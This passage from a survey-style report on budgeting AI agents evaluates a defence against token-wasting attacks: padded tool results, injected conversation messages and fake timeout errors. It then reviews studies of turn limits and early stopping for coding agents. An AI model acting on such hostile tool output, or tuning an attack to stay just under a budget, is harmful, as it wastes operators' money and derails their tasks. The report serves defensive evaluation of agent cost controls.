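| One tool result with 512 KiB of added text | 912,800 and about 211,000 | −76.9% | 3 points lower with the defence |
| Up to four 128 KiB messages added to the conversation | 274,700 and 212,800 | −22.5% | 57% and 43% |
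| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 and 207,200 | −5.1% | 43% and 48% |

The saving under false errors was small partly because the attack raised the comparison agent's token use by only about 22% over a normal run, which left little waste to prevent. The attack also stopped after four errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about a loop that would otherwise continue indefinitely. The ledger would still limit such a loop to *H*.

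The defence did worst when the attack repeatedly added text to the conversation. There, it saved about 62,000 tokens per task, worth about 19 cents at $3 per million, but the success rate fell by 14 percentage points. Many companies would rather pay the 19 cents than accept that many more failures. A larger budget might avoid some of these failures, although the attacker could then waste more tokens.

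Much of the success under attack depended on the recovery pool. Across all levels of the three attacks, Qwen completed 55% to 64% of tasks with recovery and 21% to 31% without it. A budget that only stopped the agent would therefore have left most of the attacked tasks unfinished. Recovery used less than 40% of the pool on average.

The design depends on the host being able to check whether each step is complete without relying on the agent. This is possible for invoices, because the accounts system records every booking, but much harder for open-ended research, where no database can confirm that a report is good enough. The attacks also used prepared text that didn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew the budget might stay just below it, as Zhou and colleagues' attack did with simpler limits.

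### Turn limits on coding agents

Many runtimes rely on a simple turn limit. Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested such limits on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems with tests that check the solutions. They first ran Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 without a limit. They then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the number of turns each model had used, and told the agent after every turn how many remained.

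The 75th-percentile limit was about 64 turns for Claude, 45 for Gemini and 66 for GPT-4.1. It cut costs by 24% to 68% and had little effect on the number of tasks solved. At the 25th-percentile limit, Gemini's results fell sharply with 19 turns, while the other two models' results declined more gradually. Starting with a low limit and extending it once when needed saved a further 12% to 24%.

These results probably make limits look easier to set than they are. Gao and Peng chose the limits using the same 100 tasks on which they tested them, whereas a developer has to set a limit for tasks that haven't arrived yet. An agent that produced no solution also got up to three attempts, so the limit was looser than stated.

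The countdown may have helped too. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) limited agents to 120 commands. Without a running count, the agents tended to use all 120 exploring the code and submit nothing, so the researchers added a count to every tool result.

In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) retested the extendable limit on all 500 tasks in the collection, using GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used a separate set of tasks to set the limit, which started at the 25th percentile and could be extended to the 50th. Costs fell by 41.4%, but the share of tasks solved fell by 10.7 percentage points.

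Their own method stops an agent early when it seems to have finished. After each code change or test run, the model rates its confidence in the solution, with a summary of a similar past task for comparison. For the four combinations of agent and model to which both methods apply, this saved an average of about 26% and left the share of tasks solved almost unchanged. In one combination, removing the comparison with past tasks lowered the share solved by 10.4 percentage points. Because the model's own rating decides when to stop, the method still needs a fixed maximum.

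### Longer runs and newer models

A turn limit well above the median run length can still stop runs that would have succeeded. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on five programming tasks whose median runs took between 12 and 38 turns. A limit of 60 turns stopped 112 runs, of which 108 completed successfully when repeated with a limit of 120. Agents with less detailed instructions took more turns and hit the lower limit more often, so a tight limit can disadvantage users who write short requests.

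When a run has both a turn limit and a cost limit, one may end more runs than the other. *CodeClash* (2025) allowed models 30 turns and $1 for each round of editing. Some models often ran out of turns, but almost none reached the cost limit. A developer who records which limit ended each run can see which one to raise.

*TokenEconomizer* (2026) sets its turn budget from the number of turns that successful tasks took. On a benchmark with few tasks, it starts at 30 turns and keeps that budget until five tasks have passed. The budget could stay too low if it stops long runs before they succeed, because only successful runs count towards the next budget.

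For ordinary coding tasks, the number of turns predicts cost fairly well. *TurnCost* (2026) found that it accounted for 84% of the variation in log cost between runs, while the size of tool results accounted for only 4%. Tool results were typically short, with medians between 118 and 286 tokens. The attack by Zhou and colleagues shows that a malicious tool can break this pattern.

*TurnCost* also shows why dollar savings are hard to compare. Ignoring the discount for recently processed input overstated a run's cost by about seven times on average under near-ideal conditions. Gao and Peng charged every input token at full price, so the same turn limits could save a different percentage on a real bill with the discount.
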